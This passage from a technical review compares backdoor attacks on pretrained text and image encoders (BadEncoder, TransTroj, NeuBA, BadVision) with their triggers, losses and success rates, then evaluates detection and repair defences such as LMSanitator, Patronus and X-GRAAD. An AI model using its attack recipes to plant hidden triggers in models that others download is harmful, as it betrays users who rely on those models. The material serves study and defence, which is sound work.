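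Side effects like these could alert a user, but an attacker can suppress many of them. Zhang and colleagues trained the poisoned models on four additional tasks in which triggered texts kept their correct labels, then tested them on ten tasks outside this training. With sentiment backdoors, D fell below 0.1 in most cases. For a BERT classifier of product descriptions, for example, it fell from 0.964 to 0.001. The ASR on the original sentiment task stayed above 99%. Suppression was less complete with topic backdoors, where some D values remained above 0.4.

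So a user who sees nothing unusual on one task can't assume the encoder is safe on others. To check whether the original backdoor still worked after this suppression, Zhang and colleagues planted it using IMDb and trained a new head on SST-2. The ASR ranged from 61.50% to 96.13%, depending on the model and target class. Results for news topics varied more. With sports as the target, the ASR was 83.13% for T5 but 30.94% for BART.

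The paper presents this as evidence that fine-tuning does not remove the backdoor. But the procedure it describes trains only the new head, so the results have the same limitation as the BadCSE experiments.

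## How text encoders compare with image encoders

Most tests of attacks that use reference examples have been on image encoders. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and users build classifiers on that vector much as they do with text. Some of these attacks have reported success rates near 100%, but researchers first tested the best-known one only on encoders that the user leaves unchanged, as happened with BadCSE.

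### BadEncoder

The trigger in *BadEncoder* is a white square of 10 × 10 pixels in the corner of a 32 × 32 image, so it covers about a tenth of the picture. The attacker needs one reference image of the wanted class, such as a truck, and 50,000 unlabelled images. If f is the clean encoder, g the poisoned one, y the reference image and s the cosine similarity, training minimises

L = −s(g(x ⊕ t), g(y)) − s(g(y), f(y)) − s(g(x), f(x))

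with the terms that contain x averaged over the unlabelled images. The backdoor term pulls triggered images towards the reference image. The utility term keeps clean images where they were. The objective for reference texts uses a fixed reference vector, but the target here is g's own output for y, which can move during training. The anchor term, s(g(y), f(y)), holds it in place.

The next table shows the results of leaving out one term at a time. The classifier built on the clean encoder had an accuracy of 76.14%.

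| Term left out | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Backdoor term | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Anchor term | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Utility term | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Leaving out the utility term also ruins the attack, because the resulting classifier is so poor that it misclassifies the reference image.

The main experiments used small encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 or STL10, two collections of everyday photographs, and classifiers for other datasets, including traffic signs and house numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 95.04% and 99.73%. Classifiers built on clean encoders put between 1.67% and 46.11% of the same triggered images in the target class. The 46.11% was for house numbers, where the target was the most common digit. The ASR also exceeded 98% on an encoder released by Google and on CLIP's image encoder. It was still 84.80% to 98.15% when the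 unlabelled images were photographs of food, which don't resemble the encoder's training data.

All these classifiers used a frozen encoder. The researchers ran the labelled images through it, then trained a small network on the resulting vectors. For some of the CLIP tests, they trained nothing and compared each image's vector with the vectors of class descriptions. The results show that an attacker can get triggered images classified as the attacker's target class, but they don't show that the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

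The attack's success depended heavily on the reference image. With three different pictures of trucks, the attack success rate was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier recognised only the first as a truck. Using all three together gave 99.24%. BadCSE had a similar weakness when target sentences were near a class boundary.

### TransTroj

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the user fine-tunes the whole encoder, and proposes TransTroj, an attack meant to survive this. It argues that fine-tuning erases a backdoor tied to a patch because the patch never appears in the user's images.

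Researchers who study text attacks usually draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Both conclusions can be right, because clean examples neither directly penalise the backdoor nor reinforce it.

Wang and colleagues therefore look for a trigger that resembles the target class even to a clean encoder. The user's own pictures of that class might then help to preserve the backdoor. The attack has two stages:

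1. With the encoder frozen, the attacker averages the embeddings of ten reference images into a vector r. An optimiser then adjusts a faint pattern that covers the whole image until images with the pattern have embeddings close to r. The pattern can change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. With the pattern fixed, the attacker retrains the encoder on 50,000 unlabelled images. As with reference texts, one loss moves triggered images towards r and another keeps clean images near their old embeddings.

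The formula printed for the second stage has a sign problem. It is

L = L_post + λ · L_func

where L_post is the average of d(g(x ⊕ t), r), L_func is the average of d(g(x), f(x)), and λ is 10. The paper describes d as a similarity, such as cosine similarity, but minimises L.

Suppose triggered images start with a similarity of 0.2 to r, and clean images have a similarity of 1 to their old embeddings. The printed loss is 0.2 + 10 × 1 = 10.2. A successful attack might end with similarities of 0.98 and 0.99, which raises the loss to 0.98 + 10 × 0.99 = 10.88. Minimising this loss would therefore push triggered images away from r. If the loss used a distance, d = 1 − similarity, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.12, as it should. Minus signs in front of both averages would also work. The paper's loss for the first stage has a minus sign, so the lack of one here is probably a misprint.

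Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder for 20 epochs. The table gives the ASR (%) for two convolutional encoders, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, with tasks ordered by number of training images.

| Task | Training images | BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | TransTroj, ResNet-18 | BadEncoder, VGG-11 | TransTroj, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 3,680 | 81.28 | 99.73 | 75.14 | 99.07 |
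| Caltech 101 (objects) | about 6,900 | 1.04 | 98.68 | 58.99 | 93.95 |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | about 23,800 | 26.87 | 98.79 | 33.59 | 91.47 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,200 | 5.75 | 100 | 5.71 | 94.03 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 9.81 | 100 | 9.64 | 99.51 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 50,000 | 1.12 | 100 | 3.81 | 100 |

The lowest result for TransTroj is 91.47%. With ViT, a transformer for images, TransTroj's ASR was at least 99.36% on every task, while BadEncoder's never exceeded 0.41%. BadEncoder's 9.81% on CIFAR-10 is close to 10%, the share of images in any one of ten equally common classes, so its trigger may have had no effect there.

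BadEncoder did best on the smallest dataset, and with VGG-11 its ASR mostly fell as the number of training images rose. This fits the finding for text that larger fine-tuning datasets weaken backdoors more, although the tasks also differ in classes and targets.

Most of TransTroj's advantage seems to come from its trigger pattern. When Wang and colleagues replaced the pattern with a 50 × 50 patch and kept everything else the same, the ASR for one target class fell from 100% to 68.84% on CIFAR-100, from 98.68% to 10.94% on Caltech 101 and from 98.79% to 6.29% on Caltech 256. But a plain, unoptimised wave pattern still reached 90.61% on Caltech 101 and 74.69% on Caltech 256, so optimisation isn't always necessary.

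The paper doesn't report how often the optimised pattern succeeds on a classifier built from a clean encoder. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the success is due to the backdoor and how much to an ordinary adversarial pattern.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) found that several older image attacks, including NeuBA, often fail when the user fine-tunes the whole encoder.

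All the TransTroj experiments attack image encoders, and in CLIP they attack only the image encoder. They don't show that a backdoor in BERT would be as durable, especially since the attack depends on a kind of trigger that can't be used in text.

### NeuBA on images

NeuBA gives the most direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues tested it on both kinds of encoder. For images, they tied six 4 × 4-pixel chessboard patches to vectors chosen in advance and planted these backdoors in VGGNet and ViT. They then fine-tuned the encoders on three two-class tasks: telling organic from recyclable waste, cats from dogs, and one traffic sign from another. The best trigger for each class had an ASR of 100% in every case, and clean accuracy was at least as high as without poisoning.

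They ran two other attacks in both fields. BadNet here poisons the user's own training examples, while the Softmax Attack leaves the encoder clean and searches for misleading inputs. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR (%) over the six classes in each field's three tasks.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | VGGNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 91.9–100 | 96.7–100 | 100 | 100 |
| BadNet | 100 | 96.2–100 | 81.3–91.9 | 95.4–99.5 |
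| Softmax Attack | 1.1–30.4 | 1.0–30.4 | 4.0–92.2 | 6.4–30.2 |

Image encoders were not consistently easier to attack than text encoders. NeuBA did slightly better on images, while BadNet did better on text. The Softmax Attack did better on VGGNet than on the text encoders, but its highest result on ViT was about the same as on BERT. Some of the apparent difference between images and text may therefore be a difference between convolutional networks and transformers.

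Wang and colleagues got much lower attack success rates (ASRs) for NeuBA on images: 2.92% to 13.74% with ResNet-18, 48.69% to 63.88% with VGG-11, and 56.30% to 81.95% with ViT. On Caltech 256, the ASR fell from 97.33% in the second epoch to 46.32% in the twelfth.

The image tasks have between 10 and 256 classes, which makes them hard for an attack that can't choose its target class. The NeuBA comparison also started from weaker encoders. On the pet task, its clean ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 60.43%, compared with 88.09% for the one used with the other attacks.

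The first version of the NeuBA paper also reports that the learning rate affected text and image encoders differently. With DenseNet, another convolutional encoder, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 100% at every rate from 0.001 to 0.005. With BERT, it fell significantly on three text tasks as the rate rose. Zhang and colleagues say this needs further study. The optimisers, ranges of rates and architectures all differed, so the experiment can't show that the type of data caused the difference.

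### Encoders inside vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. Developers often freeze the encoder to preserve its quality. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) attacked two such encoders, CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 and EVA in MiniGPT-4. Their attack, BadVision, also optimises a faint pattern before retraining the encoder. The target is the embedding of a single picture, such as a cat lying on a rug.

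An attack succeeds if the model's caption for a triggered picture mentions the main subject of the target picture. The attack success rate was 98% to 100% on images from five datasets. The poisoned CLIP encoder also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training by the attacker.

An attacker must manipulate more of the encoder's output to control a caption than to control a class. The language model takes the encoder's hidden states as input, and these can contain more than 40,000 numbers, whereas a classifier's input may be a vector of only 512. BadEncoder's attack success rate on captions averaged about 99% with EVA but 2.2% with CLIP. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP has too little capacity to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour.

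In BadEncoder's own tests, the attack success rate on CLIP's image encoder was over 99%, but the attack only had to control the vector that a classifier takes as input.

The CLIP result also shows that greater similarity to the target does not guarantee a successful attack. BadEncoder raised the average similarity between triggered images and the target from about 0.29 to 0.59, but the captions hardly ever described the target. BadVision reached 0.85 and nearly always succeeded. On EVA, BadEncoder succeeded with a similarity of 0.72, although EVA's clean embeddings already had a similarity of about 0.50 to the target. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore be misleading.

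Liu and Zhang also ran a control like the one missing from the TransTroj paper. They optimised a faint pattern against the clean encoders without retraining them. The pattern succeeded on 10% to 53% of images with LLaVA and on no more than 3% with MiniGPT-4, so retraining the encoder contributed a good deal to the attack's success.

These experiments don't test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the encoder never changes after the attack. That is realistic for these systems and for the CLIP text encoders in image generators, but less so for someone who fine-tunes BERT on their own labelled examples.

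### Five differences between images and text

The table lists the usual explanations for differences between the two fields and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Point | Images | Text | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | pixel values change in small steps | words change one whole token at a time | partly measured with one attack |
| Size | software resizes images to a fixed size | length varies widely | measured separately in each field |
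| What people notice | a patch, or almost nothing | an odd word or a changed meaning | mostly argued |
| Classes | many objects keep their names across tasks | many classes depend on the task | measured on images, otherwise argued |
| Usual test | first frozen encoders, later full fine-tuning | mostly full fine-tuning | visible in the experiments |

#### Pixels and words

An optimiser can slightly change each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image, measure the effect on the embedding and repeat. With text, it can calculate how to improve a word's vector, but the improved vector usually doesn't belong to any real word. Zhang and colleagues explain the Softmax Attack's weaker results on text this way. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the similar results on ViT, which is an image encoder.

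Attackers can still search for suitable trigger words, as in the stronger version of UOR. But that search spreads the triggers' output vectors apart, while TransTroj moves triggered images towards a particular class.

Directly copying TransTroj's first stage would also change the meaning of some texts. A clean encoder places words such as "excellent" near positive reviews, and adding them to a negative review changes its content. The embedding surgery in RIPPLES avoids this by using a trigger that looks neutral to a reader, but the trigger resembles the class to the model only after the attacker has changed the model.

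#### Fixed and varying size

In the BadEncoder tests, every image was the same size when it reached the encoder, so a patch of a given size always covered the same share of it. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, the attack worked once the patch measured at least 3 × 3 pixels for house numbers (about 1% of the image), 5 × 5 for STL10 (about 2%) and 10 × 10 for traffic signs (about 10%).

One trigger word is about a tenth of an average SST-2 training text but less than half a percent of an average IMDb review. Text researchers therefore count how many copies of a trigger an attack needs, a measure with no obvious equivalent for an image patch of fixed size. Length clearly affects text attacks, but nobody seems to have varied both image size and text length in one experiment.

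#### Patches and meaning

A white square added to a picture of a truck is easy to see, but the picture still shows a truck. A faint pattern also leaves the subject unchanged, and it may be invisible. Making the pattern fainter can weaken the attack, though. Wang and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) fell significantly when they lowered the limit on pixel changes from 10 to 3.

For text triggers, the trade-off is usually between looking odd and changing what the text says.

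To keep triggers hard to notice, image researchers limit the change to each pixel, whereas text researchers use perplexity, the number of added characters or human ratings. These measures have no common scale, so the claim that image triggers are easier to hide rests on examples. The claim is reasonable for faint patterns but not for white squares.

#### Objects and task-dependent classes

Wang and colleagues tested the stability of image classes by choosing targets that occur in three datasets. One poisoned encoder with "sunflower" as its target had an ASR of at least 98.68% on all three. With "leopard" and "kangaroo", the ASR was at least 97.24%. An attacker who targets "sunflower" therefore does not need to know which task the user will choose, as long as the task includes that class.

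Many text classes, by contrast, depend on the task, as with the three complaints that a delivery classifier put in different classes.

The contrast partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. Object recognition datasets share many class names, but the classes in an image task that sorts waste into organic and recyclable are specific to that task. Sentiment classes mean roughly the same thing in film reviews and product reviews. A fair test would compare image and text tasks whose classes overlap to the same extent, but no such test seems to exist.

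Even in a stable class, not every example is a good target. When Wang and colleagues used single pictures of dogs instead of the average of ten, one picture gave an attack success rate of only 6.43% because the classifier didn't recognise it as a dog.

#### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Research on text and image encoders also started with different tests. Since RIPPLES, most work on text encoders has assumed that users fine-tune the whole model, whereas BadEncoder's tests used frozen encoders. BadEncoder's attack success rates of over 95% are therefore not comparable with those of Shen's attack, whose test was harder.

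Full fine-tuning weakens some image attacks more than others. When Wang and colleagues used a CLIP image encoder poisoned by TransTroj with no further training, or trained only a new classifier on top of it, the attack's ASR was 100% on all three tasks. After full fine-tuning, it was between 98.85% and 100%. In their other tests, BadEncoder's results collapsed on most tasks. The outcome depends at least as much on the trigger and the attack as on whether the input is an image or text.

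### Whether text attacks are less studied

Backdoor research began with images. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes how researchers later adapted the attacks to text and at first concentrated on classification. *BadEncoder* suggests extending its attack to natural language processing as possible future work. But nobody appears to have counted the studies of each kind of encoder, so the claim that text has received less attention is based on impressions.

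The fixed-vector attacks by Shen's team and Zhang's team appeared in 2021, the same year as *BadEncoder*. Since then, text researchers have measured in detail the effects of text length, word frequency, the number of trigger copies and the amount of fine-tuning data. Image researchers have worked more on reference examples, optimised triggers and encoders inside larger systems.

Text encoders have been studied less than image encoders in one setting, where the attacker averages the embeddings of reference inputs and poisons the encoder, and the user then fine-tunes all of it. TransTroj tests this for images. Equivalent experiments on text-only encoders are hard to find. BadCSE comes closest, but it used one target sentence and a frozen encoder.

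Models that combine images and text could help close this gap. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) uses the same kind of objective on the text encoders of CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and LongCLIP. The trigger is always text, but the target can be the embedding of either a text or an image, so the objective isn't specific to images. The paper doesn't compare text triggers with image triggers.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares text and image triggers in generative models that accept both kinds of input. The models learned backdoors that used one trigger in the text and another in the image. For several kinds of malicious output, the text trigger alone worked close to 100% of the time, nearly as often as both together, while the image trigger alone rarely worked. So text triggers aren't inherently weak. But a model trained on both triggers at once may rely on the one that is easier to learn.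 The result also may not apply to encoders, because these models generate text instead of producing a vector for a classifier that the user trains later.

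## Detecting and removing a backdoor

A defender can check an encoder before adopting it, try to remove a backdoor during fine-tuning, or screen each text the finished classifier receives. Checking requires the encoder's weights and some ordinary text, and the defender does it once. Removing a backdoor usually requires labelled examples and extra training. Screening adds work for every text.

Many published defences don't suit someone who has downloaded an encoder. Some examine only finished classifiers, and others assume the attacker has poisoned the user's own training examples.

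### Searching for the target vector

A freshly downloaded encoder has no classification head, so a defender can't look for words that change the predicted class. But an attack with a fixed target vector makes very different texts produce almost the same output when they contain the trigger. A detector can therefore search for text that makes the outputs of some clean sentences nearly identical when added to each of them.

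Searching for a trigger word is difficult because words can't be changed in small steps. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) found that PICCOLO, an earlier detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger word, rarely reached a solution on encoders with a fixed target vector. LMSanitator searches for the target vector instead. It inserts artificial word vectors into clean sentences and adjusts them until they activate a backdoor, if there is one. An optimiser can change these vectors gradually, as it would change pixels, because they don't have to match real words.

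The defender needs the encoder's weights and some clean sentences, but no labels and no knowledge of the attack. LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 test models, half of which were backdoored. It also found 239 of the 252 backdoors in 42 models, and 11 of the 12 in two models that NeuBA's developers had published on Hugging Face.

Backdoors are presumably much rarer among real downloads than in this test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 encoders contain one and the detector is right 92.8% of the time on both clean and backdoored encoders. It would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored encoders and about 71 of the 990 clean ones, so most alarms would be false. A user with several encoders to choose from can replace a flagged one anyway, but anyone who wants to accuse a publisher needs more evidence.

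### Searching for the trigger words

Zhao and colleagues developed Patronus, which searches for the trigger words. They argue that fine-tuning leaves these words unchanged but shifts the encoder's output vectors, so a target vector found beforehand may no longer match.

Patronus starts with eight random words and inserts each into clean texts. It then uses the same kind of contrastive loss as UOR, but keeps the encoder's weights fixed and changes the words until the outputs for each word form a separate group.

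To find a better word, Patronus estimates how much the loss would change if another word, w, replaced the current one, t:

change ≈ (e_w − e_t) · ∇L

Here e_w and e_t are the words' input embeddings, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_t. Suppose e_t = (1, 0) and ∇L = (0.5, −1). For a word with embedding (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (−0.2, 0.6) and the estimated change in loss is −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7. For a word with embedding (1.5, 0.2), the estimated change is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Patronus would choose the first word because it should lower the loss. One gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary, but the estimate is rough for words whose embeddings are far from e_t, so the search takes several rounds.

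Patronus then inserts each candidate word into clean texts. It flags the word if a text's output then has a cosine similarity below 0.4 to the original output, and if the outputs of different texts containing the word have a similarity above 0.9. The trigger met both conditions in the poisoned BERT that Zhao's team measured (0.08 and 0.99), but neither in a clean BERT.

The search identified 435 of 436 poisoned encoders from eight model families. It flagged none of the 15 clean encoders, but that is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of clean encoders would still flag none of 15 about 5% of the time.

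Finding one trigger is enough to reject an encoder, but repairing the encoder or filtering its inputs works better with the full list of triggers. The next table shows the share of triggers that each method's most thorough search found in a test with 1,080 triggers in 180 encoders. The ranges cover three attacks. The times are averages I calculated from totals for 30 encoders.

| Method | Single-token triggers | Whole-word triggers | Time per encoder |
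|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator | 90–93% | 61–76% | 40 minutes to 3.5 hours |
| Patronus | 99–100% | 77–86% | 24 to 64 minutes |
| Patronus, faster search | 89–94% | 59–78% | 4 to 9 minutes |

Whole words are harder to find because the tokeniser may split them into several tokens, which spreads the backdoor over a combination.

Only about 53% of the words that Patronus flagged in backdoored encoders were triggers the attacker had planted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to training with several triggers at once, which can make the encoder respond similarly to other words. Ordinary text containing those words might therefore activate the backdoor.

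### Reference samples for defenders

A defender needs clean sentences whose outputs normally differ, so that it is obvious when an added word makes those outputs alike. Unlike an attacker's reference texts, these sentences don't have to represent one class.

The search for triggers can use sentences from outside the attacker's training data. When Zhao and colleagues searched with news articles instead of the kind of Wikipedia text used for the poisoning, the share of triggers they found fell from 91.67% to 83.33% for NeuBA but rose from 83.33% to 87.50% for POR-2.

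A language model could also write the sentences, but they would have to vary. If the encoder already gives the reference samples similar embeddings, adding a trigger can't make them much more similar. In another measurement by Zhao's team, texts rewritten in one style had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary texts.

CLIBE, a detector published in 2025, tests a finished classifier using reference samples from a corpus or a language model. It looks for a small change to the classifier's weights that makes it assign a few of these samples to a chosen class, then checks whether the same change also makes it assign other texts to that class. This should happen more readily in a backdoored classifier because the model already has a shortcut to that class. CLIBE doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger word, so it is useful when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure.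 It can't test an encoder on its own because it needs output classes.

### Detectors for images and for several tasks

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* applies the search for a common vector to image encoders. Its detector, DECREE, looks for a patch that makes many different pictures produce similar outputs. A patch that covers most of the picture could do this even to a clean encoder, so DECREE flags an encoder only if a small patch is enough. It tests the encoder itself and needs no labels. DECREE searches for patches, whereas TransTroj uses a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

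The doctoral thesis *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* presents TABDet, a "task-agnostic" detector. Here the term means that one detector handles classification, question answering and named entity recognition. It can mislead, because TABDet tests only models already trained for one of these tasks.

TABDet inserts 62,599 short phrases from Google Books into eight clean texts, at two positions in each, which makes about a million inputs per model. Backdoored models tend to give the correct answer unusually low scores on some of these inputs, even when no phrase matches the trigger exactly, because part of a longer trigger can be enough to lower the score. TABDet condenses the scores into a summary of fixed size, which a small neural network uses to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

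The network was trained on 210 models, 102 of them backdoored, and tested on another 210. Its AUC was 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen backdoored model got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 94% of the time. The AUC was 0.98 for classification, 0.93 for question answering and 0.86 for named entities. According to the thesis, the claim covers only triggers that an attacker inserts into a text, and TABDet can't handle style triggers.

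| Detector | What it tests | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator | text encoders | weights and clean sentences |
| Patronus | text encoders | weights and clean text |
| DECREE | image encoders | weights and unlabelled images |
| CLIBE | finished text classifiers | weights and reference samples |
| TABDet | finished models for three tasks | the suspect model's scores, and many known clean and backdoored models |

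### Repairing an encoder

Fine-tuning on a large enough dataset can weaken a backdoor, but most users have too little data to rely on that. Three kinds of repair are more effective.

One way to remove a backdoor is to reset some layers to random values and let fine-tuning train them again. This needs no trusted model or knowledge of the trigger, but the reset layers lose what they learned in pretraining, and any backdoor in the other layers remains.

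The second is pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute little on clean texts, since the backdoor may depend on them. PURE prunes attention heads, each of which computes one set of attention weights in a layer. It removes heads whose attention from [CLS] varies little across clean texts, evens out the attention of the rest, and then fine-tunes the model.

The third kind of repair uses the trigger words that Patronus has found. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the user adds the triggers to labelled training examples and keeps the correct labels, so that fine-tuning penalises the backdoor directly. The other needs no labels and repairs the encoder before fine-tuning by minimising

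L = L_cleanse + λ · L_fidelity

L_cleanse is the distance between the encoder's outputs for the same text with and without a trigger. L_fidelity is the distance between the encoder's outputs for clean text and those of a frozen copy of the encoder. The frozen copy can contain the backdoor because it only processes clean text. This objective resembles the attack's, but it moves the output for a triggered text toward the output for the same text without the trigger, instead of toward a target vector.

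The table shows the ASR (%) for BERT with POR-2 vectors, with a clean BERT for comparison.

| Repair | SST-2 | IMDb | OLID | Lingspam | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55 | 99.67 | 100 | 98.11 | 91.39 |
| Resetting layers | 99.54 | 99.16 | 99.93 | 44.55 | 77.61 |
| Pruning | 59.94 | 24.56 | 98.68 | 5.84 | 72.60 |
| Triggers with correct labels | 10.16 | 7.15 | 31.11 | 2.06 | 1.42 |
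| Repair before fine-tuning | 8.96 | 8.99 | 45.56 | 5.15 | 3.46 |
| Clean BERT | 8.02 | 9.25 | 30.90 | 4.12 | 5.62 |

Resetting layers did almost nothing on three of the five tasks, and pruning worked on some tasks but not others. Both repairs based on Patronus brought the attack success rate close to the clean level, except on OLID, where the repair without labels left it about 15 points too high. Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the undefended model's on these tasks.

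The repairs work only if the search finds enough of the triggers. Zhao and colleagues argue that removing most triggers also disables the others because the triggers share a region of the output space. The low ASRs in the table fit that explanation but don't establish it.

An attacker who knows about Patronus might also train an encoder to avoid detection. Zhao and colleagues tried three such attacks. Two weakened the backdoor, and the search still found most of the triggers when the third left it strong. These results are encouraging, but the developers of a defence may not think of every attack on it.

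### Defences against poisoned training examples

Some defences instead protect a user who fine-tunes a clean encoder on labelled examples that an attacker may have poisoned.

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) add a "honeypot", a small extra classifier that reads the output of the encoder's first layer. They found that the lower layers of RoBERTa contain enough information to recognise a trigger but not enough to judge the meaning of a review. The honeypot therefore learns the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones.

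Its loss strengthens this tendency. If p is the probability that the honeypot gives to an example's label, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

with q = 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies an example's gradient by √p. An example with p = 0.81 counts 0.9 times as much as usual, and one with p = 0.09 only 0.3 times as much. The honeypot thus concentrates on what it already finds easy.

The main classifier trains at the same time, but the training program drops examples that look too easy for the honeypot. It drops an example if the honeypot's loss on it, divided by the main classifier's recent average loss, is below 0.1. If that average is 0.6, a poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 gives 0.03, so the program drops it. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.66 gives 1.1 and stays. After training, the user discards the honeypot.

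Tang and colleagues compared several defences on RoBERTa and SST-2. They adapted ONION and RAP, which normally screen incoming texts, to filter the training data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %).

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | RAP | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100 | 21.86 | 82.23 | 6.56 |
| Sentence | 100 | 91.35 | 92.21 | 7.71 |
| Style | 100 | 98.50 | 77.93 | 20.87 |
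| Sentence structure | 100 | 100 | 78.75 | 22.90 |

Clean accuracy with the honeypot was between 92.39% and 93.71%, at most two points below the undefended model's. But the defense is sensitive to its threshold. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the ASR for the word trigger to 34.57%, and raising it to 0.4 cut clean accuracy to 83.54%.

None of this helps when the backdoor is already in the encoder. The user's examples are then clean, so there are no poisoned examples for the honeypot to catch.

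Another defence of this kind, which limits training, could even make matters worse. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues found that a model trained on partly poisoned data learns the task first and the trigger later. They therefore use fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or fewer trainable parameters. In one test on SST-2, reducing the number of trainable parameters cut the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

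If an encoder arrives with a backdoor, gentler training makes fewer changes to the weights that contain it. The experiments on RIPPLES and on the size of the fine-tuning dataset suggest that more of the backdoor would then survive. A user should therefore decide whether the encoder or the labelled data is less trustworthy, before copying a training recipe from a paper on defences.

### Screening incoming texts

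A user who can't retrain a classifier can try to remove the trigger from each text before classification, or reject the text.

ONION removes words that don't fit the surrounding text. It deletes each word in turn and uses a language model to check whether the rest of the text becomes easier to predict. The defender needs the language model but not the classifier's weights. Triggers made of odd letter strings stand out in this test, but so do rare names and misspellings. A trigger based on style or grammar has no single word to delete.

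In RAP, the defender prepares a rare word that lowers the classifier's confidence when added to clean text. A backdoor keeps the prediction stable, so the word lowers confidence less if the text contains a trigger. RAP rejects text that shows this smaller drop, so a false alarm leaves a customer's message unclassified.

LMSanitator can also screen texts. It stores the target vectors it found in the encoder and compares them with the output for each new text. If the output matches one of them, LMSanitator removes the trigger and classifies the remaining text. Wei and colleagues report that this reduced the ASR to below 1% in most cases. However, they designed LMSanitator for prompt-tuning, so it may fail after ordinary fine-tuning, which shifts the output vectors.

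Patronus avoids this problem by filtering out the trigger words themselves. However, only about half of the flagged words are planted triggers, so the filter may also block harmless texts.

### X-GRAAD

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) proposes X-GRAAD, which looks for a token that dominates the classifier's decision. It scores each token by multiplying two values. The first is the attention the token receives from all tokens, averaged over every head and layer, minus the mean for the text. The second is the length of the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the token's input embedding, divided by the mean for the text. This gradient indicates how strongly a small change to the embedding would affect the class's score. The highest token score in a text is the text's anomaly score.

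The four tokens of a text might receive attention of 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 2.2 (mean 1) and have gradient lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 5 (mean 2). The last token scores (2.2 − 1) × (5 / 2) = 3.0, and the other three score below zero. If 3.0 is above the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in that token and classifies the text again. The altered token no longer matches the trigger, but a reader would still understand the text.

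The defender needs the classifier's weights and some clean texts to set the threshold. Das and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of the clean scores for BERT, so X-GRAAD also alters about 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, they use the 65th percentile, so it alters about 35%.

In tests on SST-2, X-GRAAD took 44 to 50 seconds, compared with about 27 for RAP, 120 for ONION, 1,025 for fine-tuning and more than 1,600 for PURE. However, fine-tuning and PURE run only once, while the time the other three take grows with the number of texts.

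### The test on BadPre

Most experiments by Das and colleagues use backdoors built for a known task, but in one they poisoned BERT with BadPre, which trains the encoder on wrong answers for masked words. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean SST-2 reviews.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 99.1% | 94.0% |
| RAP | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| PURE | 76.0% | 93.2% |
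| ONION | 20.8% | 93.0% |
| X-GRAAD | 0.3% | 92.2% |

X-GRAAD nearly eliminated the attack and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points compared with fine-tuning alone. But a test of one attack on one dataset doesn't show that it protects generally. BadPre doesn't let the attacker choose a class, so the 99.1% depends partly on which class this classifier assigned to triggered reviews. If another fine-tuning run had assigned them to the opposite class, the same measure would have been close to zero without any defence.

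Zhao and colleagues got very different results when they tested X-GRAAD on BERT with fixed target vectors. On SST-2, the ASR after the defence was still 89.57% with POR-1 and 90.48% with POR-2. On AGNews with POR-2, it was 95.36%, slightly higher than without a defence. The difference in results may come from the type of backdoor, the triggers or the settings, but nobody seems to have tested these separately.

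ONION also did worse in their tests. The ASR on SST-2 was about 60%, and clean accuracy fell by 13 points, to 78.90%. ONION's threshold determines how many words it deletes, so different thresholds could explain part of the disagreement.

X-GRAAD's results also depend on the model. On BERT, it reduced the attack success rate of three task-specific attacks to zero on SST-2, IMDb and AGNews. On DeBERTa, the model still assigned between 2.1% and 48.5% of triggered texts to the attacker's class. Anyone who wants to rely on X-GRAAD should test it on a copy of their own classifier in which they have planted a backdoor.

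### What a user of a downloaded encoder can check

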